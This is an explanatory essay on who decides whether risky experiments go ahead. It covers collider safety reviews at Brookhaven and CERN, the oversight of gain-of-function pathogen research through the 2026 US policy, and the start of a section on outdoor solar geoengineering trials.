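CERN expected each of its two largest detectors to record about 10<sup>17</sup> proton collisions over the life of the project. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete runs of the collider. For Brookhaven, the panel used the Moon as its comparison because it has iron-rich soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10<sup>28</sup> times, whereas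 ten years at Brookhaven would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions between gold nuclei.

This is very strong evidence that colliders won't cause vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread no matter how fast the particles that made it were moving. Strangelets and black holes are harder to rule out. Particles in a collider meet head-on, so whatever they make may be moving slowly enough to stay in the Earth, just as the wreckage stays near the point of impact when two similar cars crash head-on at equal speed. A cosmic ray hits a body at rest, and the products fly on at close to the speed of light, like wreckage sliding down the road after a speeding car hits a parked one. The Moon's survival may therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

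Dar and colleagues at CERN estimated that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit a nucleus. Strangelets made on the Moon might always be that fast, but one made at Brookhaven might be slower. They therefore considered interstellar space, where cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have drifted into the gas from which stars form. Any star that contained one would eventually be consumed from within and explode like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, which limits how often this can be happening.

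The safety argument needed a different fix for slow black holes. Matter inside the Earth or the Sun would slow an electrically charged black hole to a stop even if it started fast, so the survival of both bodies is good evidence against danger from charged ones. A neutral black hole could fly straight through the Earth, so in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are the cores of dead stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is much denser. Both are dense enough to stop a neutral black hole.

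Ellis and colleagues summarize the result, which depends on the number of space-time dimensions at the scale of the collision. With seven or more, a trapped black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would be safe for billions of years. With five or six, it would grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, and astronomers observe many old ones. The argument's great strength is that it doesn't rely on Hawking radiation.

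CERN's 2008 review made a better safety case than Brookhaven's, but the laboratory's management commissioned it, and four of its five authors, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. Ellis and colleagues describe the panel that wrote CERN's 2003 review as independent experts.

### What "a comfortable margin of error" meant

Brookhaven's panel thought theory alone was enough to exclude a strangelet disaster, but it added evidence from the Moon so as not to rely on theory. This evidence was hard to apply because cosmic rays contain few nuclei as heavy as gold. The panel had to decide which natural collisions were a fair substitute for those at Brookhaven, and it tried four options. Kent converted the results into upper bounds on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth, and the panel's revised 2000 report gives such bounds directly.

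| Lunar collisions taken as a substitute | Bound from the 1999 version | Bound in the 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful bound |

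The panel preferred the top row because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was heavy enough to substitute for gold. But in 1999 it wrote that the two middle rows left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent said that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on destroying the Earth. Johnson points out that American regulators often intervene over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

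Kent later guessed that the panel's four physicists wrote this because they had treated the figure of 10,000 as a safety factor, when it was really the limit of what the evidence could exclude. If the collider were certain to make one dangerous strangelet, then on the assumptions of the second row, about 10,000 of them would have survived on the Moon over its lifetime, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a collider that is certain to destroy the Earth. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

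After Kent wrote to the panel, its members refined the calculation, deleted "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They also conceded a new gap in the evidence, because a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at Brookhaven yet leave no trace among the stars. Since the lunar argument did not cover slow strangelets and the stellar argument did not cover short-lived ones, Busza and colleagues admitted there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They considered the combination highly contrived, and it probably is, since a strangelet would need to be both slow and short-lived as well as meet the four original conditions. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), lists further scenarios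 that the evidence does not rule out but says that none of them weakens the theoretical case.

Dar and colleagues also drew a mistaken conclusion from their main bound, which was 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a million if the strangelet took up to a billion years to destroy the Earth. From the main bound they concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But 2 in 100 million over ten years is 1 in 500 million per year, which over 500 million years is consistent with a high probability of disaster. Johnson compares this to calling a house safe for a century when it floods on average once a century. Kent's published paper misstated the panel's weakest 1999 bound as 1 in 5,000, and he corrected it in 2015 after Johnson queried the figure.

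These mistakes don't make the collider dangerous, but they matter to permission because the government had seen the 1999 version. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get new authorization based on the revised case, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

### Kent's stricter standard

Kent derived 120 expected deaths from the main bound of Dar and colleagues. The same calculation gives 60,000 for the panel's weakest revised bound, 1 in 100,000. Kent also asked what limit an ordinary safety regulator would set. Apart from Compton's reported limit of three in a million, he found little evidence that anyone had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

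He took his answer from the stricter of the two British figures for nuclear waste sites, 1 in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people.

0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths per year

To keep expected deaths that low when everyone on Earth is at risk, the yearly probability has to be far smaller.

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>-15</sup> per year

That is one in a million billion. The main bound of Dar and colleagues, 2 in a billion per year, is about two million times higher than this limit. If the loss of future generations also counts, the limit becomes ten million times stricter under Kent's crude estimate of the lives at stake, falling to 10<sup>-22</sup> per year. He admits this last step is controversial.

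Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That would be a fair reply to anyone who mistook the bound for an estimate, since current theory puts the true risk at zero. Kapusta explains the difference by comparison with a lottery, which somebody is sure to win eventually. With the collider, the uncertainty is about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets, and if they don't, it can run forever without making one.

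The appeal to theory is the strongest reply to Kent's arithmetic, though it works by changing the argument.

 

Brookhaven and its defenders had said that the empirical bounds were reassuring even without theory. If the case for safety depends on theory, the public is being asked to trust physicists' understanding of matter that nobody has ever seen. That may well be reasonable, and the panel's revised report did rely mainly on theory. But the government had not received the argument in that form.

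Another objection is that Kent counts the possible harm but ignores the benefits. He calls this partly fair, since basic physics has value and a discovery might one day save many lives. But benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking. They cannot show that it is negligible, as the laboratories had claimed. Posner doubted that the benefits amounted to much. According to Johnson, Posner thought the research mainly satisfied physicists' curiosity, and that without a better reason for it, even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling argument against funding it.

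Officials at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. Kent allows for some chance that humanity would survive such an impact, and puts the risk of extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. The test uses 1 in a billion per year as its limit.

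The collider's bounds do surprisingly badly on this test. The main bound of Dar and colleagues is twice the limit, and the panel's weakest revised bound, spread over ten years, is a thousand times the limit. Only the panel's preferred bound meets it easily. Kent rejects the test anyway. He notes that everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The natural risk may not be fixed either, since astronomers may learn to deflect asteroids. Kent's objection is sound as far as permission goes, because the danger from asteroids, which nobody chose, gives no one a right to add to it.

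Kent also considers the objection that limits as strict as his would halt science. He answers that nobody had tried very hard to meet them, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened Brookhaven's bounds a great deal before the full experiment began. He wants laboratories to agree on limits in advance and to bring in experts with no stake in the result.

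### Why no court weighed the risk

Wagner, whose letter had prompted the Brookhaven review, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and New York in 2000 to stop that collider. Johnson says neither case led to any meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on CERN's collider until a fuller safety review was done. American law requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". The judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that the American contribution did not qualify because the United States was paying less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff must show before a court will hear a claim. The court found that he had not shown a credible threat of harm,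 and that an American environmental study would not have stopped a machine in Europe.

European courts also turned critics away. In August 2008 a group that included the German biochemist Otto Rössler applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which refused to issue an emergency order before the collider started up in September. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government to oppose the experiments. It held that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth. This ruling came closest to a judgment on the science, but it concerned what a complaint must contain. CERN is hard to sue because its treaties give it immunity from national courts.

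Johnson traces a more general gap in American law to two statutes of 1946. Citizens cannot sue the federal government unless it has agreed to be sued. One statute allows claims for injuries, but it excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, and it offers only money after the harm is done. The other lets courts check how agencies make rules and decide cases, but it barely covers experiments that an agency runs itself. Regulators can't fill the gap either, because the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, largely regulates its own laboratories. In the 1990s a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force recommended outside regulation to remove the conflict of interest, but the effort stalled.

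Johnson wants judges to review the safety of colliders even when they cannot follow the physics. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) proposes that a judge asked to stop a collider should examine the people and institutions behind the safety case rather than the equations. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory has kept changing, whether the reviewers have made mistakes, and whether their careers or loyalty to colleagues give them a stake in the answer. As one example from Brookhaven, Johnson notes that later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's confident dismissal of black holes. In his 2016 article he adds that judges should not defer to an agency about the risks of its own experiments, since it has an interest in underrating them.

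One advantage of the proposal is that a judge has no career in particle physics. But biased people can be right, so a court could find every fault in Brookhaven's review and still not know whether the collider was dangerous. It would also have to decide how much doubt justifies stopping a costly experiment. Posner himself thought that courts could not handle hard scientific questions well until more lawyers and judges were comfortable with science. A court in New York could bind Brookhaven but would have no more claim than the laboratory to speak for people in other countries.

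### The 2014 request and the next machines

In February 2014 Johnson and Michael Baram, another law professor, called for a new review of the Brookhaven collider's safety. They wanted it done by a nine-member commission that Congress had just created to examine whether the national laboratories were worth their cost. Zyga (2014), in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?*, reports their reasons. The collider was about to run at 18 times the collision rate it was designed for. It was also going to spend three weeks at 7.3 GeV, far below its original 100 GeV, and the 1999 panel had written that collisions at considerably lower energy would be the most dangerous.

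The move to lower energies is less alarming than it sounds, because lower-energy cosmic rays are far more common and the evidence from the Moon is therefore stronger at those energies. But the collision rate, the length of the programme and the choice of nuclei had also changed since 1999, and a review of one set of experiments doesn't automatically cover another. Physicists at Brookhaven replied that years of collisions had caused no problem. Johnson objected that a strangelet might take years or centuries to grow, so the absence of a disaster so far proved little. He wrote in 2016 that no new safety assessment had taken place.

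Some of the evidence had nevertheless improved. Ellis and colleagues used Brookhaven's own results, including collisions between copper nuclei, to support the panel's assumption that iron could stand in for gold. *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (Physics Today, 2009) reports that researchers found no strangelets in the lunar soil they analysed.

Brookhaven is now replacing the collider with the Electron-Ion Collider, which will collide electrons with protons and nuclei. The 1999 report did not consider such collisions. They involve much less nuclear matter than collisions between gold nuclei, so they ought to be even less likely to produce strangelets. The Department of Energy requires its laboratories to analyse the hazards of a new accelerator and pass a readiness review before switching it on, but the department both sets and enforces those rules.

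CERN hopes to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres in circumference that could eventually collide protons at up to 100 TeV, about seven times the energy of the present machine. Its member states will decide whether to pay for it, so only about two dozen governments will have a say. French and Swiss authorities oversee radiation safety at the site. For the more exotic dangers, the precedent is for CERN's management to commission a review. The cosmic-ray argument should still apply, since matching a 100 TeV collision takes a cosmic ray of about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> electronvolts and detectors have recorded some at 10<sup>20</sup>. But rays that energetic are much rarer than those that match the present collider, so somebody will have to redo the calculations for white dwarfs and neutron stars.

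## Oversight of gain-of-function research on pathogens, 2011 to 2026

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had got a similar result with a different H5N1 virus. According to the biochemists' society ASBMB, both men wanted to understand how pandemic flu viruses might evolve. Their experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Most such research endangers nobody, but theirs made a deadly pathogen more transmissible.

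H5N1 rarely infects people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says that people caught it from live poultry in a deadly outbreak in Hong Kong in 1997, and that there was no evidence they passed it to one another. By early 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed about 600 human cases, and nearly 60 per cent of those patients had died. Doctors probably missed many milder infections, so the true death rate may be much lower. But even a strain that killed one in a hundred of those infected would be a global catastrophe if it spread as easily as ordinary flu.

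The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Its reviewers judged whether the science deserved funding, and biosafety staff at the universities judged whether the laboratories could contain the virus. Nobody was responsible for judging whether the research was worth the chance of a pandemic. In 2004, a National Academies committee had proposed reviewing certain kinds of experiment before they began, including any that would make a pathogen more transmissible. The government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but gave it no power to screen proposals. By the time the board considered the bird flu work, in the autumn of 2011, the experiments were over and only the two manuscripts were left to discuss.

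### The dispute over publication

In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The government would then have needed a way to share the full results with the health officials and flu researchers who needed them, but it found no practical one. A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 favoured full publication. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that at its next meeting the board had to choose between full publication and none. In March it voted unanimously to recommend publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's.

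The board had to consider whether somebody might misuse the results, so its vote, which was only advisory, did not settle whether an accident in one of the laboratories might start a pandemic. The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier, because it ruled that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. None of the bodies that had ruled on the paper by then, which were an American board, a Dutch ministry and two journals, had been in a position to rule on the experiment itself.

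In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They extended it until January 2013, when they declared that it had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries whose governments had settled their rules. The halt shows that scientists in several countries can stop a line of research together, at least for a while, though the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to restart them.

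Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government published two sets of rules the following month. Under one of them, the health department would consider the pandemic risk of proposals to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals before deciding whether to fund them.

### Two estimates, millions of times apart

In the summer of 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Another of the agency's laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom of their laboratory on the NIH campus. That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked researchers with other funding to stop such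 work voluntarily.

Two months later the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health-security centre in Baltimore, published an estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They began with past accidents. American high-containment laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

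4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby then drew on models of flu transmission, in which the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontainable outbreak ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying this range by the yearly chance that a worker is infected puts the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory works with such a virus.

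The last step was to estimate the death toll. A flu pandemic may infect roughly a third of humanity. If the virus killed 1 per cent of those infected, more than 20 million people would die, and if it killed 60 per cent, about 1.4 billion would.

Low end: 0.0001 × 20,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year

High end: 0.001 × 1,400,000,000 = 1,400,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year

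Even the low figure is far above the 120 expected deaths that Kent calculated for ten years of collisions at Brookhaven. The evidence also differs, because Kent's number came from an upper limit on a risk that is zero according to current physics, while laboratory workers are known to catch the pathogens they study.

Fouchier replied in 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, arguing that an average across American laboratories was a poor guide to the risk in his own. None of the four infections behind that average had involved a virus. His staff kept the animals in sealed cabinets, wore respirators and had been vaccinated against H5N1, and the hospital had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan ready. He lowered the probability for each of these safeguards and estimated that a laboratory infection would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

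Once in 33 billion years is at least three million times rarer than once in 10,000 years. With the worst death toll above, Fouchier's figure gives:

0.00000000003 × 1,400,000,000 ≈ 0.04 expected deaths per year

Most of the gap comes from how the two sides treated safeguards. Multiplying small probabilities together is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. A tired or careless worker might put on a respirator badly and also fail to report a fever, so that two safeguards fail for the same reason. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that Fouchier had little evidence for the size of his reductions. His estimate also depends heavily on the calculation being right. If there were one chance in a thousand that he had overlooked something important, and the true risk in that case was the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, the overall risk would be at least 1 in 10 million per year,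 about 3,000 times his estimate.

Their own high figure has the opposite weakness, because it assumes a pessimistic value at every step. Nobody knew whether Fouchier's virus would spread between people, and testing this would have been unethical. A 60 per cent death rate is also hard to believe, if only because it comes from patients ill enough to be tested. The low estimate deserves more attention, and it is still alarming.

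Many people would accept the risk for a modest gain in knowledge if Fouchier was right, but hardly anyone would if Lipsitch and Inglesby were. Even 0.04 expected deaths a year is thousands of times above the limit that Kent borrowed from nuclear waste regulation. Somebody had to choose between the estimates or act without choosing. Fouchier had a stake in the answer because he was assessing his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such experiments to protect, but nobody had appointed them or Fouchier to decide for the public.

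The government commissioned another assessment, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and avoided stating how likely a pandemic was. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Biosecurity board grapples with how to rein in risky flu studies* describes a meeting 15 months into the pause where researchers largely praised the assessment but learned little about whether or when the government would resume funding. No assessment alone could have settled whether or when to resume funding, because the government had never said how many expected deaths it would accept.

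### Reviewers without names

Funding resumed in December 2017 without an official ruling on which estimate was right. The health department adopted a framework under which a committee would review any proposal to enhance a pathogen that could already cause a pandemic. The committee had to find that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would work equally well and that the project was ethically justifiable. These criteria were sensible, but the framework set no limit on probability or expected deaths, so the committee's members decided how much risk was acceptable.

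The department did not say who those members were. In 2018 the committee approved new H5N1 work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public found out only in February 2019, from a news report in *Science*. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department disclose the make-up and expertise of its reviewers and how they applied their criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not implemented the recommendation by December 2025. If people don't know who the reviewers are, they cannot check them for conflicts of interest or contest their decisions, though there are good reasons to keep some laboratory details secret, and reviewers may fear harassment.

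GAO also found that the department needed standard terms for deciding which proposals went to the committee. Officials at the funding agencies made that first selection, so the committee would never review a project they did not recognize as dangerous.

The Covid-19 pandemic turned this specialist quarrel into a political one. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says that a new policy in May 2024 was prompted partly by concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan, which had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid. President Trump's administration later said that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic through a laboratory leak, according to The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026). Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. Neither a proven leak nor a natural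 origin would show whether the reviewers had the authority to approve the work.

The 2024 policy widened the range of studies that needed special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about the risky projects it evaluated. Institutions had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025.

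### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says the order also directed the office to write guidance for ending federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in hostile countries and countries with poor research oversight, and for suspending it in the United States. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy.

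Universities that had spent a year preparing had no clear rules. In July the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health thought its wording was loose enough that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits.

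The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no replacement policy, so the temporary suspension stayed in force for more than ten months. NIH had ended or suspended projects under a notice of June 2025. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the number paused at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these were not obviously the kind of experiments that had alarmed people in 2011.

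### Who decides under the 2026 policy

The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, though the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which earlier policies had put through extra review. A project counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, letting it infect new hosts, and re-creating an extinct pathogen.

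The definition covers any harmful biological agent, whereas the older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens or on pandemic potential. It also includes consequences well short of a global catastrophe. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would count as significant, and trade losses in an agricultural commodity could too. The policy sets no numerical threshold for how probable these consequences must be.

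A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but not with enough certainty to be banned. An agency may fund it after a special review.

The scientist who leads a project classifies it first and must attest to the classification in writing. If the work might be dangerous, that scientist and a committee at the university or company weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it. Local involvement has a precedent in the 1970s, when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated recombinant DNA. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application under penalty of law.

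The funding agency checks these classifications and sends any potentially dangerous proposal it is considering funding to a single federal review body. That body has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, and the agency then decides. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is safe. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly account of its recommendations. These requirements address the main complaint about the 2017 committee. The policy calls the body independent, and it is independent of the scientists seeking funding, but not of the government, since the funding agencies create it and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

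The lead scientist must halt the work at once if it may have become dangerous, and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The agency can refuse or withdraw a grant. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, or fails to recognize and report dangerous work, may lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment for purposes of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains money by false statements.

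These powers depend on who pays for the research:

| Who does the work | Is dangerous research banned? | What the policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory using US federal money | Yes | Stop the grant and bar the recipient for up to five years |
| An institution with federal life-science grants, using other money | No | Require a yearly report of the work |
| An American laboratory with no federal money | No | Count weak oversight against it if it applies for federal funds later |
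| A foreign laboratory with no US money | No | Encourage its government to stop the work |

American laboratories, whoever funds them, must still obey separate federal law on the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens. The policy forbids federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", and for research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. In other countries, the funding agency must check that the institution meets American safety standards. The ban does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

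Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply. The second deadline was 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's date, or 25 November if counted from its release. NIH does not appear to have met either date. On 4 December, its news item *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming, but this is weak evidence because the item dates from the summer and NIH may not have updated it. Department heads separately have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance for their own departments. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. Some scientists have therefore waited almost a year and a half to learn whether their work is dangerous.

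### What the microbiologists object to

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says it wants robust oversight, but that this policy combines broad definitions with a heavy penalty. It calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and expects the ban to weaken preparation for outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk banning work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (quoted in CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

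Government officials reply that the policy spares useful research. The policy's text states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and the health department promises to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. Bhattacharya (2026), the director of NIH, writes in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the banned work can "significantly endanger American lives". The microbiologists call the policy ambiguous, but *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, presents it as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

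The text supports the complaint that the policy is ambiguous. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is banned, while one that "could potentially" produce it may go ahead after review, and the policy gives no way to distinguish them. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that leads to medicines, which is odd in a definition that triggers an outright ban. Scientists with a potentially dangerous project must also submit a risk mitigation plan, yet the policy defines this as "not a plan" for allowing potentially dangerous research. This probably means that scientists should redesign such experiments until the danger is gone, but a researcher who faces a five-year ban has good reason to want that stated plainly.

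Lipsitch, who has pressed for stricter controls for more than a decade, says the policy's application could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A narrow reading would leave almost all biology research unaffected. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) cites a count by Gene Godbold and colleagues in which only 15 of the roughly 20,000 papers that use the term "gain of function" in their title or abstract describe experiments meeting the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause on tuberculosis projects suggests that officials have so far read the rules more broadly.

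GAO found that experiments of the most dangerous type had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The microbiologists' argument that the ban may also stop many other studies is therefore stronger than any claim that the most dangerous experiments have already proved their worth.

A few critics ask about authority as well as benefits. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap the new review body fills and "who chooses who sits at the table". Under the policy, the agencies choose, and there is no seat for anyone whose only claim to one is that a pandemic would endanger them.

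### Control through money

Every American policy since 2012 has relied chiefly on the government's power to attach conditions to its grants. As the Congressional Research Service explains, no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on listed pathogens. Even NIH's basic biosafety rules bind an institution only because it has accepted NIH's money. NIH (2026) proposed in August to extend those rules to many more kinds of hazardous research, again as a condition of its awards.

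Officials can use funding rules to restrict research without waiting for Congress. The government paused a whole class of experiments this way in 2014 and again in 2025, within days or weeks of deciding to. But a president can undo such rules as easily as make them, and the 2024 policy was dropped the day before it was due to take effect. Funding rules also don't directly bind companies or foundations that pay for their own research, although a virus that escapes from a private laboratory is just as contagious.

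A funder needs more authority to approve a risky experiment than to refuse one. A foundation that declines to pay for an experiment claims no authority over anyone, and the same is largely true of a government that refuses a grant. A government that approves a grant, however, helps expose other people to the risk. The secret committee of 2018 therefore needed a much stronger right to decide than the officials who wrote the 2026 ban. The ban also harms people if it delays a vaccine, as the microbiologists fear. But withholding a possible benefit is usually easier to justify than creating a new danger, and the people who lose the benefit can at least look for another funder.

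Most of the people at risk from either decision live outside the United States. American money helped pay for the 2011 experiment in Rotterdam, and in 2018 an American committee approved further work in the same laboratory. An outbreak there would have reached Dutch families long before it reached the United States. The Netherlands had some say, because Dutch law governed the laboratory's safety and the Dutch government had asserted itself over the export licence. People in Indonesia or Egypt, which had suffered many of the human H5N1 cases, had no say with either government.

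An American refusal to fund dangerous experiments gives limited protection, because each experiment needs only one willing funder among many independent ones. The health department has asked other countries to join the United States in ending such work. The policy is that this research should not go ahead "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but according to its first footnote, stopping it even within the United States would take a new law. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2025 would set up an independent board to review high-risk research, but they too concern federal funding.

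## Outdoor geoengineering trials

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from Earth to cool it. The outdoor trials that caused the fiercest disputes were far too small to affect the climate. The best known would have released at most two kilograms of mineral dust, and the flight that its opponents stopped would have released nothing. The opponents objected to the programme that such trials might lead to. The trials therefore differ from making a flu virus that spreads easily between mammals, which is dangerous as soon as it exists.

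In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometres up, where rain would not wash them out. The particles would scatter a little sunlight back into space. Volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the following year or so.

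The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays there for centuries. Spraying would therefore hide warming without removing its cause. Suppose aircraft kept the world one degree cooler for fifty years while emissions continued, and then the flights stopped. Most of that degree of warming would return within a decade or so, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt. Climate scientists call this termination shock. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that the rise could be fast enough to threaten life on Earth. A short interruption would do much less harm, because somebody could resume the flights before most of the particles had fallen. The danger comes from a long stoppage, such as one caused by a war that left no country able to fly the aircraft.

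Large-scale spraying might also damage the ozone layer, shift rainfall and weaken the will to cut emissions. Experts disagree about how serious these risks are. At a New York panel in September 2026, a leading scientist argued that governments should treat the method as a serious option (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

### Harvard's two kilograms of dust

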